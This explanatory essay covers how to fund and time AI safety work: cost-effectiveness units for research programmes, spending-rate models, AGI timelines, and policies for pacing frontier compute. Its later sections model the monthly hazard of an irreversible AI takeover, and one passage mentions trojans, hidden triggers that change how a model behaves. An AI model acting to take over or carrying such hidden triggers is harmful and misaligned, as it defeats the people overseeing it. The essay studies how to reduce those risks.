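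Suppose forecasters give this milestone a 40 percent chance, and think that, if it is reached, the method has a 25 percent chance of working on the AI that matters at the deadline. The chance of getting a useful method this way is then 10 percent. The first estimate is easier to test, because if forecasters give 40 percent to each of 50 such milestones, about 20 should be reached, and everyone can see whether they are. Nobody can check the 25 percent until that AI exists, and defining the milestone more precisely does not improve that estimate.

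## Choosing what to fund and when

Funders have to choose what to pay for long before anyone can check estimates of research progress. With a million dollars, a foundation could employ an experienced safety researcher for two years, or give small stipends to 500 students, most of whom will never become researchers. To compare these options, it needs a common unit. It also has to judge whether research done in ten years is worth as much as research done now.

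### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models for such comparisons and published them in 2023. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less.

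*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the unit to four programmes. Over the 60 years after a programme starts, each participant contributes

role × ability × ∫ (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

A scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. The benefit of a programme is the difference between what its participants would contribute with and without it.

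In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. The programme would shift their research from an irrelevant topic to one as relevant as adversarial robustness. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

This example leaves out the time discount. In the full models, research a year from now is worth 20 percent less than research today, so work in year t has a weight of 0.8^t. With this discount, the 58 working years count as only 2.9, and the programme's score falls from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9.

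The table follows one real programme, which gave stipends to undergraduates connected with safety research projects. Its $50,000 budget was enough for about 24 students.

| What the calculation includes | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of students, with the simple assumptions above | 28 | 560 |
| Also the students' likely careers | 130 | 2,600 |
| Also ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
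| Also productivity, people leaving AI, and the time discount | 17 | 340 |

The sevenfold rise in the third row comes almost entirely from relevance, since these students have about average ability in the model. The last step divides the result by about 50, mainly because most of the research is many years away.

The Center's models also cover programmes for professionals. Three of these programmes involve trojans, which are hidden triggers that change how an AI model behaves. One is a competition to detect trojans, and the other two are hypothetical "baselines" in which a funder pays a very able researcher to study them.

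| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
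| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The highest score is about 6,000 times the lowest. Atlas did badly mainly because it spent so much on each participant, while the summer course only slightly changed the relevance of its students' later work. The social event did well because it cost very little, but a funder couldn't spend a million dollars as effectively, since that would mean paying for 190 such events. The modellers warn that the ranking could change at other budgets.

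### What the scores rest on

Readers of the student evaluation found the baselines hard to believe. One asked how paying a scientist for a single year could produce 84 years of research. In the model, this scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs before small deductions for timing and productivity. The PhD student's figure also starts at 100, but the role weight of 0.1, lower productivity and the discount over five years reduce it.

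The assumption about ability also affects the comparison with the students, most of whom have roughly average ability in the model. If the baseline scientist were average too, the score for paying a scientist directly would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group would look eight times as cost-effective instead of slightly less so. Another reader found that the ability settings in the published code all equal one, and asked where the factor of ten came from.

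The inputs are mostly guesses by the Center's staff and people who run such programmes, often made after "a short moment of thought". The organisers of Atlas were too busy to help. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence the programmes had gathered and which were the Center's own views. This distinction matters most for relevance, because replacing one plausible opinion with another can change a result a thousandfold. A 10 percent chance of moving someone from irrelevant work to work with a relevance of 100 counts the same as a 1 percent chance of moving them to work with a relevance of 1,000.

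The time discount is just as contentious. The modellers defend a 20 percent annual discount by arguing that new research fields grow exponentially, so starting one a year earlier might leave it 20 percent larger today. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research done eight years from now, when a student might be finishing a PhD. But someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent *more* valuable each year, because better AI models will be available to study, would trade a year of research now for less than three months then. The student group, which includes some PhD students, ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

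QARYs are probably most useful for comparing similar programmes, where errors in relevance and discounting partly cancel. They can't show whether to fund research or lobbying, because they assign no value to a politician's labour.

### From research to reduced risk

A QARY is still a unit of effort, so a funder who wants to know how much danger a programme removes needs a conversion rate. The usual assumption is that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage c:

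new risk = old risk × (1 − c)^(number of doublings)

This is a form of logarithmic returns. If c is 5 percent, ten times as much research cuts the risk by 16 percent.

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used this formula in 2026 to build a career calculator. The calculation starts with a 0.75 percent risk of an AI catastrophe and a field that produces 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years in total. A new graduate adds 1.7 of these before AGI arrives, which is 0.00016 of a doubling. With c at 5 percent, that lowers the risk by about 6 in 100 million. The student multiplies this by 30 percent, because someone else might have done much of the same work, and then by 90 billion, an estimate of the present and future lives at stake. The result is about 1,700 lives. At an adjusted cost of $5,400 to save a life through the best global health charities, the career is worth as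 much as donating $9 million to them.

The calculator's published total is $13.6 million. The student gives 5 percent as the default value of c but mentions 7 percent in a reply to a reader. Using 7 percent produces a total of about $13 million.

The student took the value of c from another forum user's suggestion of 5 to 10 percent, and says that nobody has measured c and that the value has no empirical basis. Yet the answer is almost proportional to c. The value is also hard to reconcile with other models. Gan's scenario requires a 57-fold cut in hazard. If each doubling of research cut the hazard by 5 percent, that would take 79 doublings, which is more research than any budget could buy. If each doubling halved the hazard, six would be enough. So a 5 percent rate makes a career in safety research look valuable, but it also implies that research alone can't make a large risk small.

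A comparison with global health charities can help a student decide whether to enter AI safety, but one reader pointed out that it doesn't help someone choose between ways of reducing catastrophic risk. A funder already committed to safety needs to know how c differs between programmes.

### Work that makes things worse

The same reader thought the calculator's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. In the reader's view, much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Work on today's models might also draw people away from more important problems.

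The student proposed allowing for this by assuming a 90 percent chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. The expected cut is then 8 percent instead of 10. It would fall to zero only if each doubling raised the risk by 90 percent in the harmful case.

Those odds are an average for the whole field, but a funder needs odds for each project. A project that makes chatbots more obedient, for example, is more likely to help companies sell them than one that tests for deception. The reader who raised the objection thought that adjusting the inputs mattered less than a theory of why past work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. That seems right, though a funder still has to turn the theory into odds to compare grants.

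The QARY examples do not account for harmful research. Their lowest relevance is zero, so a programme that moved someone from harmful research to useless research would get no credit.

### Why timing matters

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord described five effects that make labour worth more at one time than another, only one of which favours waiting.

- **Nearsightedness:** Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so early work may turn out to address the wrong risk, or a problem that others would have solved anyway.
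- **Course setting:** Changing direction does more good the earlier it happens.
- **Self-improvement:** Skills and better organisation are worth more to people who have longer to use them.
- **Growth:** Work that attracts money or people can multiply the labour available later.
- **Serial depth:** If research has to go through many stages in order, somebody has to start early.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending a decade mostly building resources and choosing a course, then doing more direct research. He made an exception for early research that would show which risks were real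 or make the field respectable.

This advice relied on having 25 to 35 years, since surveys at the time gave 2040 or 2050 as the median date for human-level AI. If an hour spent on recruiting grows by 21 percent a year, about the growth rate of the number of technical safety researchers since 2010, it becomes 117 hours after 25 years but only 2.1 after four, which is roughly how far away the Metaculus median now is. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait when the systems that matter may resemble ones researchers can already study. Both changes favour direct research, as does the end of Ord's decade of preparation.

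### A model of how fast to spend

Money raises the question in its simplest form, because a funder can invest it and spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends x on research and y on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With the central guesses filled in, the model is

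dM/dt = iM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is money, which starts at $4 billion, and i is its annual return, which starts at 20 percent and falls towards 8.5 percent. R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 2^0.3 (about 1.23) times as much new research. Research becomes obsolete at 3 percent a year and influence at 25 percent. The factor c shrinks as other groups compete for influence, until a unit of influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

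Research and influence combine into preparedness S through the function that Whitfill and Wu used for compute and labour, with γ as the weight on research:

S = (γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)))

The constants l and S₀ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. (The appendix prints only the denominator of this fraction, evidently by mistake.) The funder wants the spending schedule that maximises

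∫ p(t) × Q(t) × exp(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The last term is a 2 percent discount for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer solved this numerically for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cells have ranges because the text gives different figures in different places.

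| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent. Compared with spending a steady 4 percent, the best schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median.

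A harder problem can be a reason to spend more slowly or more quickly, depending on how soon AGI arrives, because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve, a little more preparedness hardly changes that chance. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is close, there is no time to save, so the funder should spend quickly and try to reach the steep part anyway.

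### How far to trust the spending rates

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". In a later addition, he replaced most of the fixed inputs with ranges and looked for schedules that did well across many random draws. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. These rates are a better guide than the 35 percent, which applies only if the problem is hard and the median date is eight years away.

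The 20 percent return, an important input, was out of date within weeks. It was based on the growth in wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, and more than half of the 2022 total was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives growth of about 7 percent a year. The conclusion still partly holds, because Cook and Corlouer had also tried a return of 10 percent falling to 5. With that return, the best spending rate was lower but still above what funders were spending.

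The model also omits research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far away. Spending can't delay AGI in the model, and AI can't speed up safety research except through adjustments to other inputs. One commenter who studied the equations thought they contained mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable.

The commenter's example was the optional "fire alarm", after which the funder knows that AGI is near. Research before the alarm depends on spending to the power of 0.3, and research after it depends on spending to the power of 0.05. Measuring the same spending in dollars instead of millions of dollars therefore multiplies research before the alarm by 63 and research after it by only 2. The results in the table assume no alarm, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

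It isn't clear whether funders are still spending too slowly. Manifund's estimates imply spending of $1.85 billion in 2026, which would be 46 percent of the $4 billion in the model, but the money available has presumably grown too.

### A simpler model with slower spending

Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should time their giving, built a simpler model. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The date of AGI and the total research needed both follow log-normal distributions. Everyone dies unless the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. If humanity survives, the funder's utility is the logarithm of the remaining money.

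In Dickens's model, if the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, and then about 3 percent a year once the median date is a few decades away. If the median is only ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is closer, but for a median about a decade away, Cook and Corlouer's rates are five to seven times as high as Dickens's.

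Much of this gap probably comes from different assumptions about how money turns into research. Dickens assumes that a funder can buy any amount of research at once, so it loses nothing by waiting and then spending a great deal. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the returns to each year's spending diminish sharply. Suppose a funder has $100 million, earns 10 percent a year, and knows that AGI will arrive in ten years. It could spend $236 million by waiting until the final year, or $148 million in total by spending $14.8 million every year.

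| How research depends on a year's spending | All in the final year | Spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 236 | 148 |
| Spending to the power of 0.3 | 5.1 | 22.4 |

The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row. In the first row, waiting produces 1.6 times as much research as spreading the money out, but in the second it produces less than a quarter as much.

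The funder in Dickens's model also values money left over after AGI, which is a reason to save some. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out this value but includes influence, which becomes more expensive over time. A funder who thinks influence matters therefore has a reason to buy it early, although it fades quickly.

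Dickens acknowledges that money can't instantly produce research. The newer model is more realistic on that point, because new staff take time to train. But nobody has measured the exponent of 0.3, and if it were much closer to 1, waiting would look much better.

### The value of knowing the date

The best spending rate depends on when AGI will arrive, so better forecasts help funders. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the spending model to estimate by how much. It compares a "short" forecast (median 2027) with a "medium" one (median 2039). For a funder who goes from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, changing the spending schedule to match raises the discounted chance of success by 40 percent. The gain is 20 percent for the opposite change.

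Few studies could change a funder's mind that much. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the medium forecast should expect at most about a 5 percent chance that new evidence will make them sure of the short one. The expected gain from seeking that evidence is therefore at most about 5 percent of 40 percent, or 2 percent. Cook also found that smaller changes, such as from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the short forecast, hardly affected the results. A funder who is roughly undecided can therefore plan around that uncertainty without losing much, while one who feels certain has more to gain from checking.

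### Does work aimed at early dates do more good?

Some people argue that safety work should focus on the possibility that AI arrives soon, even if that is unlikely. They think a small group could achieve more in that case, because few others will have started preparing and today's safety researchers have close ties to the leading companies. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this argument. "Leverage" here means how much good a strategy does if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that is.

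Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is a good one. A Forethought note compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It gives two people's estimates of how good each would be without a takeover, calculated as the chance of avoiding four other ways of losing most of the future's value, including a tiny group seizing power and people with bad values being in charge. One person put the four chances for 2027 at 76, 97, 57 and 50 percent, which multiply to 21 percent.

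| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second person | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29 or 54 percent more than preventing one in 2027. A faster transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a later one gives authoritarian governments more time to catch up. A group would need to cut the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

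Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy people who can start at once probably meet that condition, and should focus on early dates. Funders probably don't meet it, because new organisations need years before they can spend large sums well. A later, slower transition might also let funders pay for huge amounts of AI labour. The probabilities are guesses in a rough research note, and the two people disagree about the value of the future by a factor of three to five. But the recommendation relies only on the ratios between dates, and they disagree less about those.

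### Planning for many dates

It may be a mistake to choose between short and long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that experts disagree so much that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His median for AI that could take over the world, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. In August 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

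Slow projects remain worth considering under a broad forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by then, so a book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. Founding a research field or training students can take five to ten years to produce results. If a project that slow is someone's best option before they account for AI timelines, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time afterwards.

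The 80 percent depends on Ord's forecast. Under the Metaculus forecast from October 2026, the book is more likely than not to come too late, although the two forecasts use different definitions of AI. The Center for AI Safety's discount is steeper, since work five years away keeps 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of its value. Ord also notes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. He treats this as a separate reason to act early, which can outweigh the chance of missing the deadline.

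Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond preparing for an early arrival and started to assume one, and so neglected projects that need five years or more.

### Dividing a budget

In an invented example, a funder has $100 million and considers two scenarios. In the short one, which has a 40 percent chance, dangerous AI arrives in three years, and only quick projects, such as testing current models, finish in time. In the long one, it arrives in twelve years, and the useful projects are slow ones, such as training researchers.

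Suppose that each doubling of the total spent on quick projects cuts the risk in the short scenario by a fixed number of percentage points, and likewise for slow projects in the long scenario. The next dollar's benefit is then proportional to

(chance of the scenario × points per doubling) / (total already spent on it)

The best division makes this equal for both types of project, so total spending on each should be in proportion to its numerator. If a doubling is worth one point in either scenario, the funder should spend $40 million on quick projects and $60 million on slow ones. If it is worth two points in the short scenario and one in the long, the numerators are 0.8 and 0.6, and the funder should spend $57 million on quick projects.

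How a funder should split its budget depends on what other funders spend. If others already spend $150 million on quick projects and $50 million on slow ones, a funder with $100 million should divide it so that the combined $300 million still follows the weights.

| Situation | Quick projects | Slow projects |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, equal effect per doubling | $40m | $60m |
| Alone, double effect in the short scenario | $57m | $43m |
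| With other funders, equal effect | $0 | $100m |
| With other funders, double effect in the short scenario | $21m | $79m |
| As above, but quick projects also help in the long scenario | $79m | $21m |

The fourth row illustrates Ord's concern about the field as a whole. This funder should put most of its money into slow projects because others have neglected them, even though it believes quick projects have twice the effect per doubling. In the last row, a dollar spent on quick projects is also worth a quarter as much as a dollar spent on slow ones if AI arrives late, which is enough to reverse the split between them. One commenter on Forethought's note expected work aimed at early dates to carry over well to later ones, and less well in the other direction. Whether the commenter is right matters more for this funder than small changes in the forecast.

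Mistakes matter less than the table suggests. If the last row is correct but the funder follows the fourth, it loses only about 10 percent of the benefit its $100 million could have brought. Putting everything into slow projects would lose 19 percent.

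## What extra time is worth

A funder has to take the arrival date of dangerous AI as given, but governments and AI companies may be able to postpone it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for postponing it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan's summary of the essay, slower capability gains could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, interpretability and testing. Amodei also thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with today's models than they could a few years ago.

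The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, turns the same idea into four options for the American government:

- **A pause.** Companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers, so nobody can train a stronger model.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies must spend, for example, 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research.
- **A lag.** Companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
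- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group thinks a well-run risk cap would be best, because it slows companies only when slowing reduces danger. It would also be the hardest option to run, since companies would press the assessors for low estimates and a hostile government could use it to punish a company. Minimum shares are easier to check, but regulators can't reliably tell safety research from capability research. The group therefore proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety compute, so that a company that secretly used it for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

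### Danger per month and danger per step

Slowing down isn't automatically safer. Gan's model distinguishes state hazard, the danger from models already in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard is higher for more capable models and builds up every month, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances. A company that takes twice as long to reach the same level therefore faces the same step hazard but spends twice as many months exposed to state hazard.

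Safety research has to offset the hazard that those extra months add. Suppose models in use carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, and the steps to a higher level carry a total hazard of 0.4, spread evenly over the time they take. The table shows the total hazard for a fast and a slow schedule.

| Later hazard that a month of safety research removes | Ten months | Twenty months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
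| 4.2% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 8.3% | 0.34 | 0.29 |

If the research achieves nothing, going slowly adds danger. If research productivity is 4.2 percent a month, the extra time makes almost no difference, and at 8.3 percent it cuts the total danger by about a seventh. The case for delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these units.

Gan finds the same pattern in a fuller model. When safety research is useless, minimum shares that postpone AI by up to a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag raises it by 16.8 points. The lag is worse because most of the delay it adds comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

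A year's pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even when researchers learn nothing from it. The company's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rapid steps are disproportionately dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could increase risk instead, which is why the AI Futures Project worries about compute accumulating during an international agreement that later collapses.

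### How the model works

Gan models the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. One company, or several acting as one, divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, these get 50, 5 and 45 percent respectively. Total compute, K, doubles every six months.

Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

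dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute for capability research. The factor φ(F) increases tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research. Growth is therefore slow at first and very fast later. At full speed the company needs 18 months, and covers half the range in the last three.

Safety knowledge S grows at the rate

dS/dt = 0.0861 × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))

where s is the share of compute for safety research. The expression in brackets is the learning multiplier, which equals 1 at the usual 5 percent. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half increases with the square root of the share.

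Moving compute into safety research therefore speeds up learning only to a limited extent. A 25 percent share makes learning 1.6 times as fast. Adding capability research's entire share to safety's own makes it 2.16 times as fast, and using every chip, which is twenty times the compute, makes it 2.74 times as fast. These figures assume that half of learning requires dedicated compute and that the speed of this half grows with the square root of compute. If all learning required dedicated compute, with the same square root, the last figure would be 4.5.

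Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard occurs in the last three months.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

The numbers start from an AI Futures Project example in which a takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap enforced by outside assessors reduces that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

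Gan turns the two percentages into a rate of learning in three steps.

1. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511.
2. Gan treats the risk cap as if it were a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share. The company's first model is not very dangerous, so waiting adds only 0.018.
3. The year of research then has to reduce the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or to 35.6 percent of what it was. Twelve successive monthly cuts of 8.3 percent do this.

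The drop in risk from 75 to 40 percent after a year's pause is therefore an input to the model, not a prediction, and 8.3 percent is the rate that produces it. The second step is also a large assumption, as Gan acknowledges. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure applied to a scenario in which assessors police companies throughout the takeoff, which would bring benefits such as safer designs and better monitoring that have little to do with a pause.

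The rate depends heavily on the judgement behind it. If the risk cap reduced the danger only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give 3.6 percent a month. The starting figure of 75 percent is also high by most people's standards. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

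### What a government could promise

A government might want to promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be for the government to keep both promises. The scenario's ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

As the first section explained, the strongest model needs safety knowledge of 4.05, which takes at least 17.2 months to reach at the fitted rate of research. There are 30 months available (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), so research has to be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted rate.

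That calculation puts every chip into safety research and leaves none for developing the AI. Gan's second figure, 0.69, comes from a feasible schedule. The company first uses all its chips for safety research for a year, without advancing capability. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month development with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the other seven eighths for safety. It finishes with safety knowledge of 6.8 at the fitted rate. It needs 4.74, because at the end it faces step hazard as well as state hazard, and 4.74/6.8 is about 0.69.

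When productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a better schedule would work. Above 0.69, both promises can be kept, but customers get nothing for two and a half years. Higher productivity allows less demanding schedules, as the table shows.

| Schedule | Productivity it needs | Service lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the ceiling | none | 75% |
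| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% of compute on safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

The five-year losses look small because customers receive far more service in the later years, when chips are plentiful and models are better. Over two years, customers lose about half of their service under the second and third of these learning schedules.

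A government that fixed only the ceiling could face a long delay. If the companies slowed down just enough to comply, the delay would be a year at the fitted rate, 25 months at half that rate and 52 months at a quarter of it. A ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. Thirty months with the hazard exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risks in the table are much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

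The bounds of 0.57 and 0.69 are precise, but they are calculated from guesses, and changing one of those guesses by 20 points can make the promises incompatible. For example, if the risk cap would have reduced the danger only to 60 percent, refitting the scenario with the same ceiling gives a minimum learning time of 31.5 months, which is longer than the 30 available.

### Who gives up the compute

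Additional compute for safety research has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two by how much service customers lose. Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately but delays nothing. Taking chips from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees when it finishes.

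In the paper's comparison, chips taken from customers have already raised the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. From there, a further chip taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. Whether taking it from capability research also means a smaller sacrifice depends on what happens to the released chips.

| Source of the compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service |
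|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the released chips | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers causes the same loss as taking it from capability research if customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. If their share is higher, the compute should come from customers, and if it is lower, some should come from capability research too.

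This threshold depends on the inputs. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute instead of 50, cutting it becomes a smaller sacrifice than taking chips from customers, even when customers could use every released chip. One leading company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may not be capability research, but the figure suggests that cutting capability research may realistically be the smaller sacrifice. The case for cutting it is also stronger when the alternative is to take many more chips from customers, because each additional chip they lose hurts them more than the last.

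Some of the benefit of extra time may be available without any delay. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the company spends most of the additional safety compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent with every milestone still on schedule. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on the fitted rate of learning, so they are no more certain than the rest of the scenario.

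### Rivals who don't stand still

The 12-month delay limit represents competition from China, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The main model uses a fixed limit, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) replaces it with a rival that does its own research and also copies the leader. The rival starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. It has less to copy as it catches up, so closing the gap takes 12 months.

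Gan fitted this rival to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, so the model can't confirm that estimate. But it shows that the year could easily shrink, because a rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If the delay is limited to 4.4 months and the ceiling stays the same, the productivity that any policy requires rises from 0.57 to 0.77 of the fitted rate. A policy of learning for the whole delay before developing requires slightly more than the fitted rate.

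The rival is also dangerous. In this version, a risk ceiling and a lag both make the leader's development safer but increase the danger to the world as a whole. They slow the leader mainly at the end, when the rival can catch up and have a very capable model with less safety knowledge. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly. A single delay limit can't represent these effects because it treats a rival as harmless until it takes the lead.

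If both countries pause together, neither falls behind, but each must be able to detect secret development in time to respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The AI Futures Project's own plan for an international agreement has a five-year pause. Gan's exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country stands to gain, but the finding that cheating gets easier seems solid as long as chip stocks grow.

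Companies in the same country are rivals too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three of them competing for a commercial prize. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning, and the company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less. Extra time could therefore be worth a great deal to the companies collectively, even though none would choose it alone.

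### What waiting costs people alive today

Gan counts lost service as a downside of delay, but not the deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. Those deaths are central for the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing if it went well.

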